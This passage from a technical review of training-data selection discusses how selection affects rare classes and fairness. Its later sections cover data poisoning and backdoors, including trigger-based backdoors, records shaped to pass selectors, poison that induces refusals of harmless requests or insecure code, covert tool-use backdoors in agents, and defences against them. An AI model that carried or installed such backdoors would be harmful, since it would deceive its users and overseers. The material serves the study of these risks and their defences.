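3. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such sum makes the model fit every label.
4. All weightings that bring the training loss to zero from the same starting point therefore produce the same model.

Zhai assumes that each example's weight settles at a positive value, to guarantee that the loss reaches zero. Selecting only the highest losses breaks this assumption, since most weights are zero at any step. But the four steps hold without this assumption. If the mean of the worst losses reaches zero, so does every other loss, and the rule leads to the same model as uniform sampling. Kawaguchi and Lu's different minimum therefore matters only if the model can't fit all the data or if training stops early.

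Zhai proves similar results for linear classifiers and very wide networks. In a small demonstration with five images of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1, uniform weights, fixed group weights and group DRO all produced the same linear model. A penalty on large parameters made the models differ only when it was strong enough to keep the training loss above zero.

Removing examples avoids the problem. This may explain why, in experiments by Idrissi and colleagues, cutting groups to equal size worked reliably over long training runs, while reweighting them needed careful early stopping. They illustrated the difference with a linear classifier that had one reliable feature, one misleading feature and 1,200 random ones. With ordinary training, the classifier used the misleading feature for the majority and memorised the minority through the random ones. Cutting the groups to equal size made it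 rely on the reliable feature. Sampling the groups equally also did this, but worst-group accuracy declined if training went on too long.

The objection is weakest for models trained for less than one pass over their data, since they never fit every example.

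## What learnability scores do to rare classes and groups

Learnability scores keep most wrong labels out of training because they subtract the loss of a reference model, which can't predict those labels either. But a reference model that trained on few members of a group also predicts that group badly, even when the labels are right. The subtraction then lowers the scores of rare valid examples just as it lowers those of wrong labels:

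| Example | Current model's loss | Reference model's loss | Learnability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Rare valid | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Wrong label | 4.5 | 4.4 | 0.1 |

Ranking by loss puts the mislabeled example first, the rare one second and the common one last, and ranking by learnability reverses this order. Keeping only the top third by learnability leaves just the common example for training, although the current model's loss on the rare one is twice as high.

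A reference loss of 1.7 means that the reference model gives the correct label a probability of 18%. After training on more examples of the same kind, it might give 67%, for a loss of 0.4. The rare example would then score 1.6, the highest of the three, although the example itself has not changed. More data would reduce the reference model's loss on a rare group, even though Mindermann and colleagues call that loss "irreducible".

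The rare example may be selected later. As the model learns the common examples, their loss falls, and once it is below 0.5, they score less than the rare example's 0.3. But the reference model's weakness also limits how long rare examples keep this advantage. Common examples score −0.2 when their loss reaches zero, and rare examples score the same once their loss falls to 1.5. At that point, the model gives a rare example's correct label a probability of only 22%, but the rule ranks it no higher than a common example that the model has learned perfectly.

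The preference for typical examples is partly deliberate. Mindermann and colleagues argue that when two examples have the same loss, a model should train on the one more similar to the rest of the data, because that lowers the loss on more of the holdout set. If a group makes up 1% of the holdout set, lowering its average loss by 1 lowers the overall average by only 0.01.

The rest of the harm to rare groups comes from the shortcuts that make the score practical. In the exact version, the reference model would also learn from the training data, so its loss on a rare group would fall as training went on. Freezing the reference model in advance helps against wrong labels but also preserves its weaknesses on rare groups. On Clothing-1M, the reference model trained on about a tenth as much data as the main model and reached only 62% accuracy. Mindermann and colleagues also use the version of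 the reference model with the lowest holdout loss, which usually comes early in its training. Maini and colleagues found that networks learn small subgroups late, so this choice probably makes the reference model especially weak on them.

According to the same paper's ethics statement, selection may favour rare groups, because the model learns majority groups sooner, or disfavour them, because rare groups "affect the loss on holdout data less".

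### Eighty rare classes in CIFAR-100

Mindermann and colleagues tested this on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100. They kept all 500 training images from each of 20 randomly chosen classes and 6%, or 30 images, from each of the other 80, so the 20 common classes made up about 80% of the data. If they split this data in half, as they did with the ordinary CIFAR-100, the reference model trained on about 15 images of each rare class and 250 of each common one.

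The highest-loss and highest-gradient-norm rules selected more images from the rare classes than uniform sampling did. The learnability rule selected slightly fewer than uniform sampling, whether the reference model was large or small. Both reference models had higher losses on the rare classes.

The shortfall was probably modest because the two effects in the ethics statement partly cancelled out. The reference model's high losses on the rare classes lowered their scores, but the common classes' scores also fell as the main model learned them. The shares are averages over 150 epochs, so rare classes may have been scarce early on and more frequent later. The shares also measure only exposure, not how well the models classified the rare images.

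Mindermann and colleagues present the result as a success. They assume that the test data has the same imbalance, so each common class counts about 17 times as much towards average accuracy as each rare one. The same result should concern anyone who needs the model to work on all 100 classes.

### Class weights in REDUCR

Bankes, Bogunovic and colleagues (2023), in *REDUCR*, modified the learnability score to protect the class on which the model does worst. Their method works as follows:

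1. Train a separate reference model for each class on the holdout data. Examples of that class count ten times as much as others in the image experiments and five times as much in the text experiments.
2. Give every class *c* the same weight, *w*, with the weights adding up to 1.
3. At each step, score every candidate by

   Σ *w*(*c*) · max(0, current model's loss − loss of the reference model for *c*),

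   summing over all classes, and train on the top 10%.
4. Multiply each class's weight by exp(−η·*a*), then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 again. Here *a* is the total score that the class's own reference model gives the selected examples, minus the current model's average holdout loss on the class.

A class with a high holdout loss therefore gains weight, but slowly, because η is only 0.0001. Ignoring the scores of the selected examples, if one class's holdout loss is 1.5 higher than another's, its weight relative to the other class grows by a factor of e^0.00015 per step, or about 4.5 over 10,000 steps.

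The weights help because each reference model is especially good at its own class. Suppose the class of the rare example in the first table has almost all the weight. If the reference model's probabilities match its training data, counting the class ten times multiplies the odds of that label by ten. The probability of the correct label then rises from 18% to 69%, the reference loss falls from 1.7 to 0.37, and the score rises from 0.3 to 1.63.

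The same calculation suggests that class weights could bring wrong labels back into training. If the wrong label in the table is also that of the favoured class, the reference loss on that example falls from 4.4 to 2.2 and its score rises from 0.1 to 2.3, above the rare valid example's score. The effect should be smaller in practice because several classes usually share the weight.

Without the max(0, …) in the score, even a small weight on one class could push useful examples far down the ranking, because a reference model that specialises in that class may have very high losses on others. Bankes and colleagues found that this limit made the end of training more stable. In experiments on CINIC-10, removing either the current model's loss, the reference losses or the holdout losses lowered worst-class accuracy. Without the holdout losses, the weights favoured different classes in different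 runs.

### Worst-class accuracy on six datasets

Bankes and colleagues compared their method with uniform sampling, the learnability score and the loss-based sampling of Loshchilov and Hutter. Each method kept 10% of the candidates. The loss-based method samples by rank, so the example with the highest loss is about 100 times as likely to be picked as the one with the lowest. This is milder than a cut-off, because that example is still only about 4.7 times as likely to be picked as the average one.

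Each cell gives worst-class accuracy, then average accuracy, in percent. QQP is a set of question pairs labelled by whether the two questions mean the same thing.

| Dataset | Uniform sampling | Loss-based sampling | Learnability score | REDUCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.0 / 85.1 | 76.1 / 88.9 | 78.8 / 90.0 | 83.3 / 90.0 |
| CINIC-10 | 64.7 / 79.5 | 64.8 / 79.3 | 69.4 / 82.1 | 75.3 / 81.7 |
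| CIFAR-100 | 10.6 / 57.9 | 17.6 / 59.8 | 16.0 / 61.0 | 26.0 / 62.2 |
| Clothing-1M | 39.2 / 69.6 | 40.4 / 69.6 | 27.8 / 71.1 | 53.9 / 72.7 |
| MultiNLI | 74.7 / 79.2 | 74.6 / 76.9 | 76.7 / 80.9 | 79.5 / 80.3 |
| QQP | 73.2 / 85.1 | 80.0 / 86.3 | 78.2 / 86.9 | 86.6 / 87.0 |

On Clothing-1M, the learnability score raised average accuracy by 1.5 points but lowered worst-class accuracy by 11.5 points. On the other five datasets, it raised both.

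The drop on Clothing-1M is suggestive but could still be due to chance, because the results varied a lot between runs. The standard deviation over five runs was 10.2 points for the learnability score and 5.4 for uniform sampling, which makes the drop about 2.2 standard errors.

If the drop is real, the reference model's blind spot is a plausible cause, since one of the 14 clothing classes is especially rare in the training data. But the drop could also come from Clothing-1M's many wrong labels, or from the difference in class mix between its training and test data. Separating these causes would require the reference model's loss on each class and each class's enrichment factor, in addition to the accuracies.

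The five improvements are weak evidence that rare classes are safe. In CIFAR-10, CINIC-10 and CIFAR-100, all classes are the same size, so the worst class is hard for a reason other than rarity, such as looking like another class. A reference model trained on plenty of examples of such a class can still identify the learnable ones. MultiNLI's classes are also similar in size. QQP is clearly unbalanced, because Bankes and colleagues removed examples from one class until it made up 22% of the data, but a class that size is hardly rare.

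The worst class may also differ between methods, so worst-class accuracy can rise even when a particular class gets worse. The measure is especially noisy on CIFAR-100 because each class has only 100 test images.

### The stopping point and an artificially rare class

Bankes and colleagues repeated the comparison on every dataset except CIFAR-100, this time using worst-class accuracy on validation data to choose among the models saved during training. On QQP, this change alone raised uniform sampling from 73.2% to 84.5%. The learnability score reached 82.6%, so it went from leading by 5 points to trailing by 1.9. It stayed ahead of uniform sampling on CIFAR-10, CINIC-10 and MultiNLI.

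On Clothing-1M, the learnability score rose to 32.2%, still below uniform sampling's 39.2%, and loss-based sampling rose to 49.0%. The uniform-sampling results for Clothing-1M and CIFAR-10 match to the second decimal in both comparisons, so the researchers probably didn't choose the uniform-sampling models again. If they had, uniform sampling might have done better, which would widen the learnability score's deficit on Clothing-1M.

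In a more controlled experiment, they reduced one CIFAR-10 class from 10% of the data to 2.5% or 1%, in both the training data and the data used for the reference models. They did this separately for cats and dogs, which networks easily confuse. As the class became rarer, worst-class accuracy fell less under REDUCR than under uniform sampling or the learnability score. With cats at 1%, REDUCR's median worst-class accuracy over ten runs was 14 points higher than the learnability score's. This supports using class weights to counter rarity, but it doesn't establish that the learnability score is worse than uniform sampling for a rare class, which would require comparing those two directly.

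REDUCR had the highest worst-class accuracy on all six datasets, and its average accuracy was never more than 0.6 points below the learnability score's. Its worst-class lead is less certain on two of the datasets. The CIFAR-100 results come from 10,000 training steps, and after 10,000 more steps, loss-based sampling reached a similar worst-class accuracy. With a different network on Clothing-1M, REDUCR again had the highest mean worst-class accuracy over three runs, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

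The method also needs one reference model per class. For CIFAR-100, Bankes and colleagues grouped the 100 classes into 20 broader ones so that they needed fewer reference models. Class weights don't distinguish between groups within a class, so a weight on "not blond" or "blond" would do nothing specifically for blond men.

### Selecting once, before training

Data pruning selects examples only once. A preliminary model scores every example, the researcher deletes the lowest-scoring ones, and a new model trains on the rest. A class deleted this way cannot return to training, whereas under online selection an omitted class may return when its score rises.

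*DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) compared five pruning methods with random deletion on several image datasets. Two of the methods were based on gradient norm, and another used Toneva and colleagues' count of forgetting events. All five left large differences in accuracy between classes, although for several methods the differences were slightly smaller than after training on the whole dataset.

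The method that failed most clearly keeps examples whose predicted probability varies most during training. With one network on CIFAR-100, it had arguably the best average accuracy but very poor worst-class accuracy. When it kept 10% of the images, it deleted some classes entirely. It mostly deleted images from classes on which the network was already weak, which lowered average accuracy only a little because the other classes made up for them.

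The other methods tended to delete more from easy classes, yet this rarely improved worst-class accuracy. Vysogorets and colleagues explain why with two equally sized classes of points on a line. The narrow class has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the wide class has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. A classifier assigns every point to the left of a threshold to the narrow class and the rest to the wide one. The threshold with the lowest average error misclassifies 4.8% of the narrow class and 12.1% of the wide one. Moving the threshold further left can make both error rates 9.1%.

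Randomly deleting half of the narrow class moves the best threshold to this fairer position. Deleting the easiest points, those near each class's average, also removes more of the narrow class but hardly moves the threshold, because the deleted points are far from the boundary and the points near it keep their original proportions. Raising a difficult class's share of the training data may therefore barely improve its accuracy if the rule also chooses unrepresentative examples. In online selection too, a class could have an enrichment factor above 1 without benefiting.

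Vysogorets and colleagues' method, DRoP, sets a quota for each class and randomly deletes examples to meet it. The fraction it keeps of each class is proportional to the class's error rate on validation data. For two equally large classes with error rates of 10% and 40%, keeping half of the data means keeping 20% of the first class and 80% of the second. Training on half of CIFAR-100, selected this way, gave a worst-class accuracy of 45.4%, compared with 35.8% for the whole dataset, but average accuracy was just under 6 points lower. Training on the whole dataset with class weights proportional to the same error rates raised worst-class accuracy by 5.7 points.

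DRoP also improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but there it needed group labels to set the quotas. Its quotas could backfire if a class has a high error rate because of wrong labels, since random deletion within the class would keep many of them.

Pruning doesn't always widen the differences in accuracy between classes much. A network trained on 80% of ImageNet was almost as accurate on each of the 1,000 classes as one trained on all of it, whichever of three scores was used to choose the images. Accuracy fell slightly on only the hardest classes. But removing 20% of the data is mild, and the ImageNet experiments also set a minimum size for each class, which was half of what it would have been if every class had lost the same share of images. Without this minimum, pruning by score made class sizes more unequal and lowered average accuracy. So the small effect on ImageNet doesn't contradict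 the large one on CIFAR-100, where pruning removed far more data and there was no such minimum.

### Balancing the holdout set

Since the problem starts with the reference model, one remedy is to change its training data. Mindermann and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, training it on an unbiased holdout set, which would implicitly give all groups equal importance in selection.

The suggestion fits the score's derivation. The score estimates how much training on an example would improve the model's performance on the holdout set, so if each group has an equal share of that set, a small group's errors count as much as a large one's. This could also require little labeling, because only the holdout set needs group labels, not the much larger training pool.

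But balancing the holdout set can't make up for missing information about a rare group. If a group makes up 1% of a holdout set of 100,000, it has 1,000 members. If everyone else belongs to one majority group, cutting that group to the same size would leave the reference model with only 2,000 examples, so it would get worse at predicting the majority. Repeating the rare group's 1,000 examples avoids this loss but adds no new kinds of example, and the reference model may memorise them. Only collecting more examples of the rare group avoids both problems.

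The holdout labels also have to be right. If annotators systematically mislabel one group, a reference model trained on their labels learns the mistake. Training examples with the same mistake then get a low reference loss and a high learnability score, so the rule selects them over correctly labeled examples from that group. Random label errors don't have this effect.

### Setting each group's share directly

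*FairBatch* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020) controls how much of each batch comes from each group, which requires group labels for all the training data but no reference model. One of its aims is equal opportunity, meaning that among people whose true label is positive, the model predicts a positive label equally often in every group.

To achieve this for men and women, FairBatch keeps the total share of positive examples in each batch fixed. After each epoch, it compares the model's losses on each group's positive examples. If the loss on women is higher, the next batches contain slightly more positive examples of women and fewer of men. Roh and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on the losses, these adjustments bring each group's share within one step of its best value. The proof covers a single difference between two groups and assumes that the model trains fully before each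 adjustment.

With logistic regression on COMPAS, FairBatch reduced the equal-opportunity gap between men and women from 0.239 to 0.022, while accuracy stayed at 68.1%. On Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, the gap fell from 0.054 to 0.011 and accuracy from 84.5% to 84.4%. When FairBatch was used to fine-tune a network that predicts gender from photographs, with race as the group, accuracy stayed at about 89%, whereas cutting the groups to equal size reduced it to 59%.

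*Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) likewise reports that balancing the groups within each batch reduced unfairness on test data when added to several existing fairness methods.

FairBatch can also work with loss-based selection. Roh and colleagues first set each group's share and then sampled high-loss examples more often within each group. On 3,000 artificial examples, the combination reached similar fairness in about 50 fewer epochs than FairBatch alone. They didn't try it on real data.

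The same design should help with learnability scores, because each example would compete only with others from its own group. A reference loss that is too high by the same amount for every member of the group would then not affect the ranking. LOOM had a similar problem, giving a minority source too little weight, and comparing examples only within their own source fixed it. But a fixed share can force the selection of bad data. If a batch contains 20 candidates from a group and 12 have wrong labels, selecting 15 from the group means training on at least 7 wrong labels.

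### Two remedies on faces with biased labels

In *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested two methods, FairBatch and one guided by a holdout set, on predicting gender in three collections of face photographs. They defined groups by race in UTKFace and FairFace, and by heavy makeup in LFW-A. They corrupted training labels at rates that depended on the group, at two levels of bias.

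The holdout-guided method, BADS, learns a weight for each training example so that the model also fits a small holdout set, which the researchers assume to be fair. Like learnability scores, it relies on a good holdout set to steer selection, though it doesn't compute such a score. Fair-BADS, the researchers' own method, adds group labels, learns separate weights and model parameters for each group, and pulls them towards a common centre. The table gives accuracy in percent, then the equal-opportunity gap, for ordinary training and the three methods. The Fair-BADS column is for the version that measures differences between groups by Wasserstein distance, roughly how far one distribution would have to move to match another.

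| Dataset and bias level | Ordinary training | BADS | FairBatch | Fair-BADS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, 0.2 | 84.8 / 0.088 | 81.6 / 0.141 | 80.3 / 0.123 | 85.1 / 0.116 |
| UTKFace, 0.4 | 77.0 / 0.291 | 75.1 / 0.303 | 72.1 / 0.294 | 78.7 / 0.309 |
| LFW-A, 0.2 | 88.4 / 0.041 | 88.4 / 0.056 | 88.9 / 0.051 | 90.2 / 0.042 |
| LFW-A, 0.4 | 82.1 / 0.192 | 83.4 / 0.122 | 78.0 / 0.182 | 85.9 / 0.052 |
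| FairFace, 0.2 | 71.6 / 0.198 | 66.1 / 0.203 | 68.5 / 0.168 | 71.8 / 0.165 |
| FairFace, 0.4 | 65.6 / 0.402 | 63.2 / 0.400 | 62.9 / 0.357 | 66.2 / 0.350 |

BADS clearly narrowed the gap in only one of the six settings, so a holdout set assumed to be fair didn't reliably make selection fair. FairBatch narrowed the gap in three settings and lowered accuracy in five. These results are much weaker than those on COMPAS and Adult, probably because FairBatch measures the groups' losses against the training labels. Equal losses don't ensure that the groups are treated equally when those labels are biased.

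Fair-BADS had the highest accuracy of the four throughout, but it too narrowed the gap in only three settings. Each result is the average of three runs, and many of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. The experiment tests biased labels more than rarity, so it provides little evidence of how a balanced holdout set would work for a small group with correct labels.

### Label classes as a stand-in for groups and languages

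The experiments by Mindermann and colleagues and by Bankes and colleagues tested learnability scores on data where the rare categories were label classes. The experiments on faces, COMPAS and Adult covered demographic groups but didn't use learnability scores. The effects of these scores on demographic groups, dialects and low-resource languages are therefore inferred from results on label classes.

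Rare classes are an imperfect substitute for underrepresented groups. A model can have a high loss on a rare class just because it has learned that the label is uncommon. A reference model that predicted from label frequencies alone would have a loss of 4.6 on a class with 1% of the data and 2.3 on one with 10%. A demographic group spread evenly across the labels doesn't have this disadvantage, so the reference model's loss on it is high only if the group's examples look unfamiliar or follow different patterns. Tests on rare classes may therefore overstate the problem for such groups.

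With languages, even the direction of the effect is hard to predict. A reference model trained mostly on English will have a high loss on Welsh, but the score depends on how much higher the current model's loss is. Suppose the current model has a loss of 8 on a Welsh text and 4 on an English one, while the reference model has losses of 5 and 3. The Welsh text scores 3 and the English one 1, so the rule would favour Welsh. If the reference model had trained on almost no Welsh and had a loss of 7.8 on the Welsh text, that text would score only 0.2 and the rule would favour English. The result depends on how much of the language the reference model was trained on, which is usually easier to find out than the effect on the finished model.

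## When selection admits poisoned examples and when it screens them out

Wrong labels and rare examples get high scores by accident, but an attacker can also deliberately add or alter examples to change the trained model's behaviour. These are called poisoned examples. Some install a backdoor, which makes the model do what the attacker wants when its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, and behave normally otherwise. The trigger may be a phrase or a faint pattern in a picture. Ordinary tests rarely contain it, so they can miss a backdoor. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the attacker gets the intended result. Other poisoned examples need no trigger and change the model's behaviour in general, for example by making it refuse harmless requests.

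Most poisoning experiments assume that the attacker controls part of the data but not the training program. When the program selects which examples to train on, the outcome also depends on whether the attacker knows how it will score them. Selection may keep out most of the poisoned examples if the attacker doesn't know this, but it may fill the selected data with them if the attacker does.

### Backdoors that a network learns quickly

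In a common attack on image classifiers, every poisoned picture contains the trigger and has the same wrong label. Suppose 2,500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 are poisoned this way. Unlike random wrong labels, these are consistent, so the network learns the trigger quickly. Once it gives the poisoned label a probability of 0.99, the loss on these pictures is 0.01 and the entropy about 0.08. A clean picture whose label has a probability of 0.7, with the rest spread evenly, has a loss of 0.36 and an entropy of 1.27. A rule that favours high loss or high entropy will then skip the poisoned pictures.

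Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, based a defence on this effect. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images poisoned, scored every image by that network's predictions, and trained a new network on only the highest-scoring images. In their first tests, the trigger was a faint second picture laid over the photograph.

Three of the scores measured uncertainty at a single epoch: the entropy, the gap between the two highest class probabilities, and how far the highest probability fell short of 1. Generally, less than 5% of the selected images were poisoned, but this share and the attack success rate varied a lot between runs. These scores became even less reliable late in training, because by then the network was nearly certain about most clean images too.

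Scores that combined several epochs were steadier. One such score, EL2N, adds up the distance between the predicted probabilities and the recorded label, which equals the length of the gradient at the network's output. It held the attack success rate to between 2% and 6%, but it failed against another attack whose trigger was a slight warping of the picture. Toneva and colleagues' count of forgetting events also gave steady results, but it didn't stop even the first attack.

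Zhao and Wressnegger's own score is the cumulative entropy,

(1/*T*) · Σ *H*ₜ(*x*), summing over *T* epochs,

where *H*ₜ(*x*) is the entropy of the prediction for image *x* at epoch *t*, rescaled so that the lowest value in the dataset is 0 and the highest is 1. The sum preserves the evidence from early training. If a poisoned image has the highest possible uncertainty for two of 40 epochs and none afterwards, it scores 0.05. A clean image with a rescaled entropy of 0.3 throughout scores 0.3. The full defence has four steps:

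1. Train on all the data for 10 epochs and use the network's uncertainty to decide how many images to keep.
2. Continue for 40 epochs. In each one, train on everything and then briefly on the most uncertain images with softened labels, which makes the network even less certain about them.
3. Add each image's rescaled entropy to its total after every epoch.
4. Discard this network and train a new one on the highest-scoring images.

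Without a defence, each of the eight attacks tested succeeded at least 95% of the time. With the defence, success rates ranged from 0.8% to 5.7%, while average accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 94.4%. The selected sets contained 54–58% of the images, and at most 0.54% of the selected images were poisoned, an enrichment factor of 0.11. Each of the five earlier defences in the main comparison let at least one attack succeed more than half the time.

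The worst of these sets still contained about 150 poisoned images. Zhao and Wressnegger also simulated attackers who knew how images were scored and made the poisoned ones harder to learn. In the most damaging test, this raised the attack's success rate against the defence to 30%. But it also weakened the backdoor, which succeeded only 71% of the time with no defence. An attacker who needs the network to learn a trigger therefore has to give up some of the backdoor's strength to make the poisoned images more likely to be selected.

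### Records that a supplier shapes to score well

Poisoned examples don't have to be easy to learn, and their supplier may know which scores will get them selected. Ren and colleagues studied a case in which a developer fine-tunes a language model on instructions and responses from several suppliers, one of them hostile. The hostile supplier knows which selector the developer uses and can test records on a copy of it, but can't change the selector, the clean data or the training, or see which records the developer keeps.

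The researchers tested three harms (refusing harmless requests, stating false facts and writing insecure code) and six selectors. LESS and BIDS estimate a record's influence on a target task, IFD measures its difficulty, DEITA and AlpaGasus rate its quality, and InsTag selects for topic variety. In the main experiments, the selector kept 15% of the records. The table gives results for six of the harm-selector pairings.

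| Harm | Selector | Enrichment of shaped records | Change in behaviour | General benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | IFD | 6.07 | 0% → 94% refused | 73.2 → 73.0 |
| Refusals | DEITA | 0.93 | 0% → 1% refused | 73.2 → 73.0 |
| False facts | DEITA | 3.64 | truthfulness down 7.2 points | changed by less than 0.5 |
| False facts | AlpaGasus | 0.20 | truthfulness down 0.3 points | almost unchanged |
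| Insecure code | DEITA | 6.67 | 0% → 57% insecure | 0.86 → 0.87 |
| Insecure code | IFD | 0 | no training run | no training run |

With IFD, the same kind of refusal records had an enrichment factor of only 1.21 when the supplier didn't shape them to the score, so at a budget of 15%, shaping raised the survival rate of the poisoned records from about 18% to 91%. For insecure code, DEITA reached the highest possible enrichment factor at the same budget by selecting all 93 poisoned records, which went from 6% of the pool to 42% of the training data.

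No selector in the table was safe against all three kinds of poison. DEITA slightly lowered the share of refusals in the selected data but greatly raised the share of the other two harms, while IFD raised the share of refusals and screened out the insecure code. A developer therefore can't test a selector on one kind of poison and assume that it will handle the others. Benchmark scores hardly changed even when the model refused nearly everything in the refusal test, so a developer who monitored only general ability would not have noticed the problem.

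In tests where IFD kept only 5% of the records, a stronger scoring model increased the enrichment of false facts, from 2.84 with an 8-billion-parameter model to 7.04 with a 32-billion-parameter one. Enrichment also rose as poison became scarcer, from 7.04 when it made up 10% of the pool to 12.81 when it made up 0.5%. The poisoned share of the selected data still fell, from 70% to about 6%.

Filters for text quality can also admit poisoned examples. In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that these filters remove many openly harmful records, but the harmful share of the data can still rise if a filter removes harmless records at a higher rate. When the researchers tailored harmful records to score well on quality, more than 90% of them passed a filter that discarded 90% of the data, an enrichment factor above 9.

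### How much of the harm comes from the selector

A model may behave badly after fine-tuning because the selector concentrated the poisoned examples, or because they would have worked at any concentration. Ren and colleagues compared LESS with random selection to tell these explanations apart, and the selector clearly mattered for shaped refusal records. When LESS chose the data, these records had an enrichment factor of 5.18 and the model refused 19% of requests. With a random selection of the same size, the factor was 1.11 and the model refused 1%.

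In the control for false facts, by contrast, IFD's choice of poisoned records made no measurable difference. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 825 records, 200 of them poisoned. IFD chose the poisoned records in one run, and the researchers drew them at random from the same pool in another. Accuracy on a test of truthfulness was 30.7% both times, compared with 36.2% after training on clean data.

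However, that control fixed the number of poisoned records, and the main effect of a compromised selector is to raise that number. The pool contained 5,500 records, 500 of them poisoned, so a random selection of 825 would include about 75 poisoned records, not 200. The experiment doesn't show how much less harm those 75 would have done. Each condition was also run only once.

Training on the whole pool, with all 500 poisoned records, lowered truthfulness by an average of 3.4 points over three runs, while training on the selected data, with only 200, lowered it by 6.2. This suggests that the share of poisoned records matters when they contain false facts, perhaps because true answers in the clean data counteract the false ones. But the 3.4-point drop was not statistically significant, and the two training sets also differed greatly in size.

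### Why the number of poisoned documents matters

For backdoors, the number of poisoned examples seems to matter much more than their share. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using more clean text for the larger ones. The backdoor, which made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents and at none with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. When the researchers fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests containing a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also made little difference.

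Dilution is therefore a poor defence, and a selector can decide whether enough poison gets through. If the pool contains *m* poisoned documents, the number in the selected data is

*E* × budget × *m*.

With 1,000 poisoned documents and a budget of 10%, random selection admits about 100, too few for the gibberish backdoor. A selector with an enrichment factor of 2.5 admits 250, and one with a factor of 10 admits all 1,000. A factor below 1 does not guarantee safety. If the pool contains 10,000 poisoned documents, a selector with a factor of 0.5 still admits 500.

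Training once on the whole pool would expose the model to at least as many poisoned documents as selection could admit from it. The danger is greatest when developers use selection to search a much larger pool than they could train on, because an attacker then has many more places to put a poisoned document.

The figure of 250 is not a universal threshold. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) tested a backdoor that makes an AI agent use a tool covertly. In 161 fine-tuning runs, success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share, but no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750, and most successes came with about 1,000 or more. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw language model into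 an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that, with 0.1% poison in the initial training data, backdoors in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters survived such training on clean data, although the test counted a success if just one of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command.

Lowering the proportion of poisoned examples doesn't always help. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on poisoned examples that all contained a trigger. It gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, no more than before training. When clean examples without the trigger made up 80% of the data, the rate rose to 16% on prompts with the trigger. Their explanation is that training gave the model no reason to connect the bad behaviour with the trigger until it included similar tasks without the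 trigger. A selector could therefore strengthen or weaken a backdoor by changing only which clean examples enter training.

### Checking suppliers and combining selectors

Ren and colleagues propose two defences that don't require anyone to recognise poison. The first tests whether a selector picks one supplier's records more often than chance would explain. Suppose the pool has *N* records, the selector keeps *k*, and a supplier contributed *n*. If its records are no better or worse than average, the probability that at least *x* of them survive is

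Σ C(*n*, *j*) · C(*N*−*n*, *k*−*j*) / C(*N*, *k*), summing over *j* from *x* upwards.

For example, if a supplier contributes 50 of 1,000 records and the selector keeps 100, the expected number of survivors is 5. The probability of 15 or more is about 1 in 24,000, which would justify an investigation. But if the same attacker splits the 50 records evenly across five supplier accounts, 15 can survive with only 3 from each account. The probability of 3 or more survivors out of 10 is 7%, which is unremarkable. When Ren and colleagues spread the poison over six suppliers, the detection rate of their stricter version of the test was only 28.5% for false facts and 17% for insecure code.

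The test also depends on accurate records of who supplied what. It can flag an honest supplier whose data is unusually good, so a positive result justifies inspecting the records but does not prove an attack.

The second defence selects records that two dissimilar selectors both rank highly. The developer adds the available selector whose ranking correlates least with the original one, gives each record the worse of its two ranks, and keeps the records that then rank best. A record that one selector places in the top 1% and the other at 60% is ranked at 60%, so it will probably not be selected if the developer keeps 15% of the records.

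The combined rule lowered the enrichment factor from 3.59 to 0.67 for false facts and from 6.67 to 0 for insecure code. With this defence, the fine-tuned model wrote no insecure code in 90 tests, compared with 56 cases without it, and the loss of truthfulness shrank by 75%. The combined rule kept roughly 90–96% of the valuable clean records that the first selector would have chosen, while the second selector alone would have kept only 51–60%.

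The rule does not protect against poison that both selectors rank highly. IFD and LESS each enriched the refusal records more than fivefold, so requiring them to agree would probably not have kept those records out. Ren and colleagues tested a supplier who knew both selectors and chose records to suit the combined rule. The rule still admitted no insecure code, and the enrichment of false facts rose only from 0.44 to 0.56. But this supplier could only choose among existing records, and one who wrote new records with both scores in mind might get more poison through. Requiring agreement could also exclude some rare valid examples if only one selector ranks them highly.

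Defences that look for agreement among several features of the data have similar trouble with small amounts of poison. *TraceGuard* (2026), which filters training data for models that handle both images and text, adjusts how much data it removes according to how much poison it detects. It can still miss small sets of poisoned examples, and it sometimes removes a lot of clean data to find them. Removing a fixed share doesn't solve the problem either. In one test, removing a fixed 5% left the attack success rate at 97.6%.

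### When the score changes during training

Zhao and Wressnegger's defence and the selectors that Ren and colleagues attacked all choose data before the final training run. Online selection scores examples with the model it is training, so it could protect much less well against simple backdoors.

The predictions of Zhao and Wressnegger's first network reveal the poisoned examples because the network has learned the backdoor. They then discard that network, whereas online selection keeps the one it trains. Suppose a batch of 1,000 candidates contains 50 poisoned pictures with wrong labels, and the rule trains on the 100 with the highest losses. If the network already recognises ordinary objects but not the trigger, all 50 poisoned pictures may be among those 100. If so, after five such steps the network has trained on 250 poisoned examples. By the time it predicts their labels easily and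 the rule stops selecting them, it has learned the backdoor. As with memorised wrong labels, a low enrichment factor late in training therefore does not show that the network is safe.

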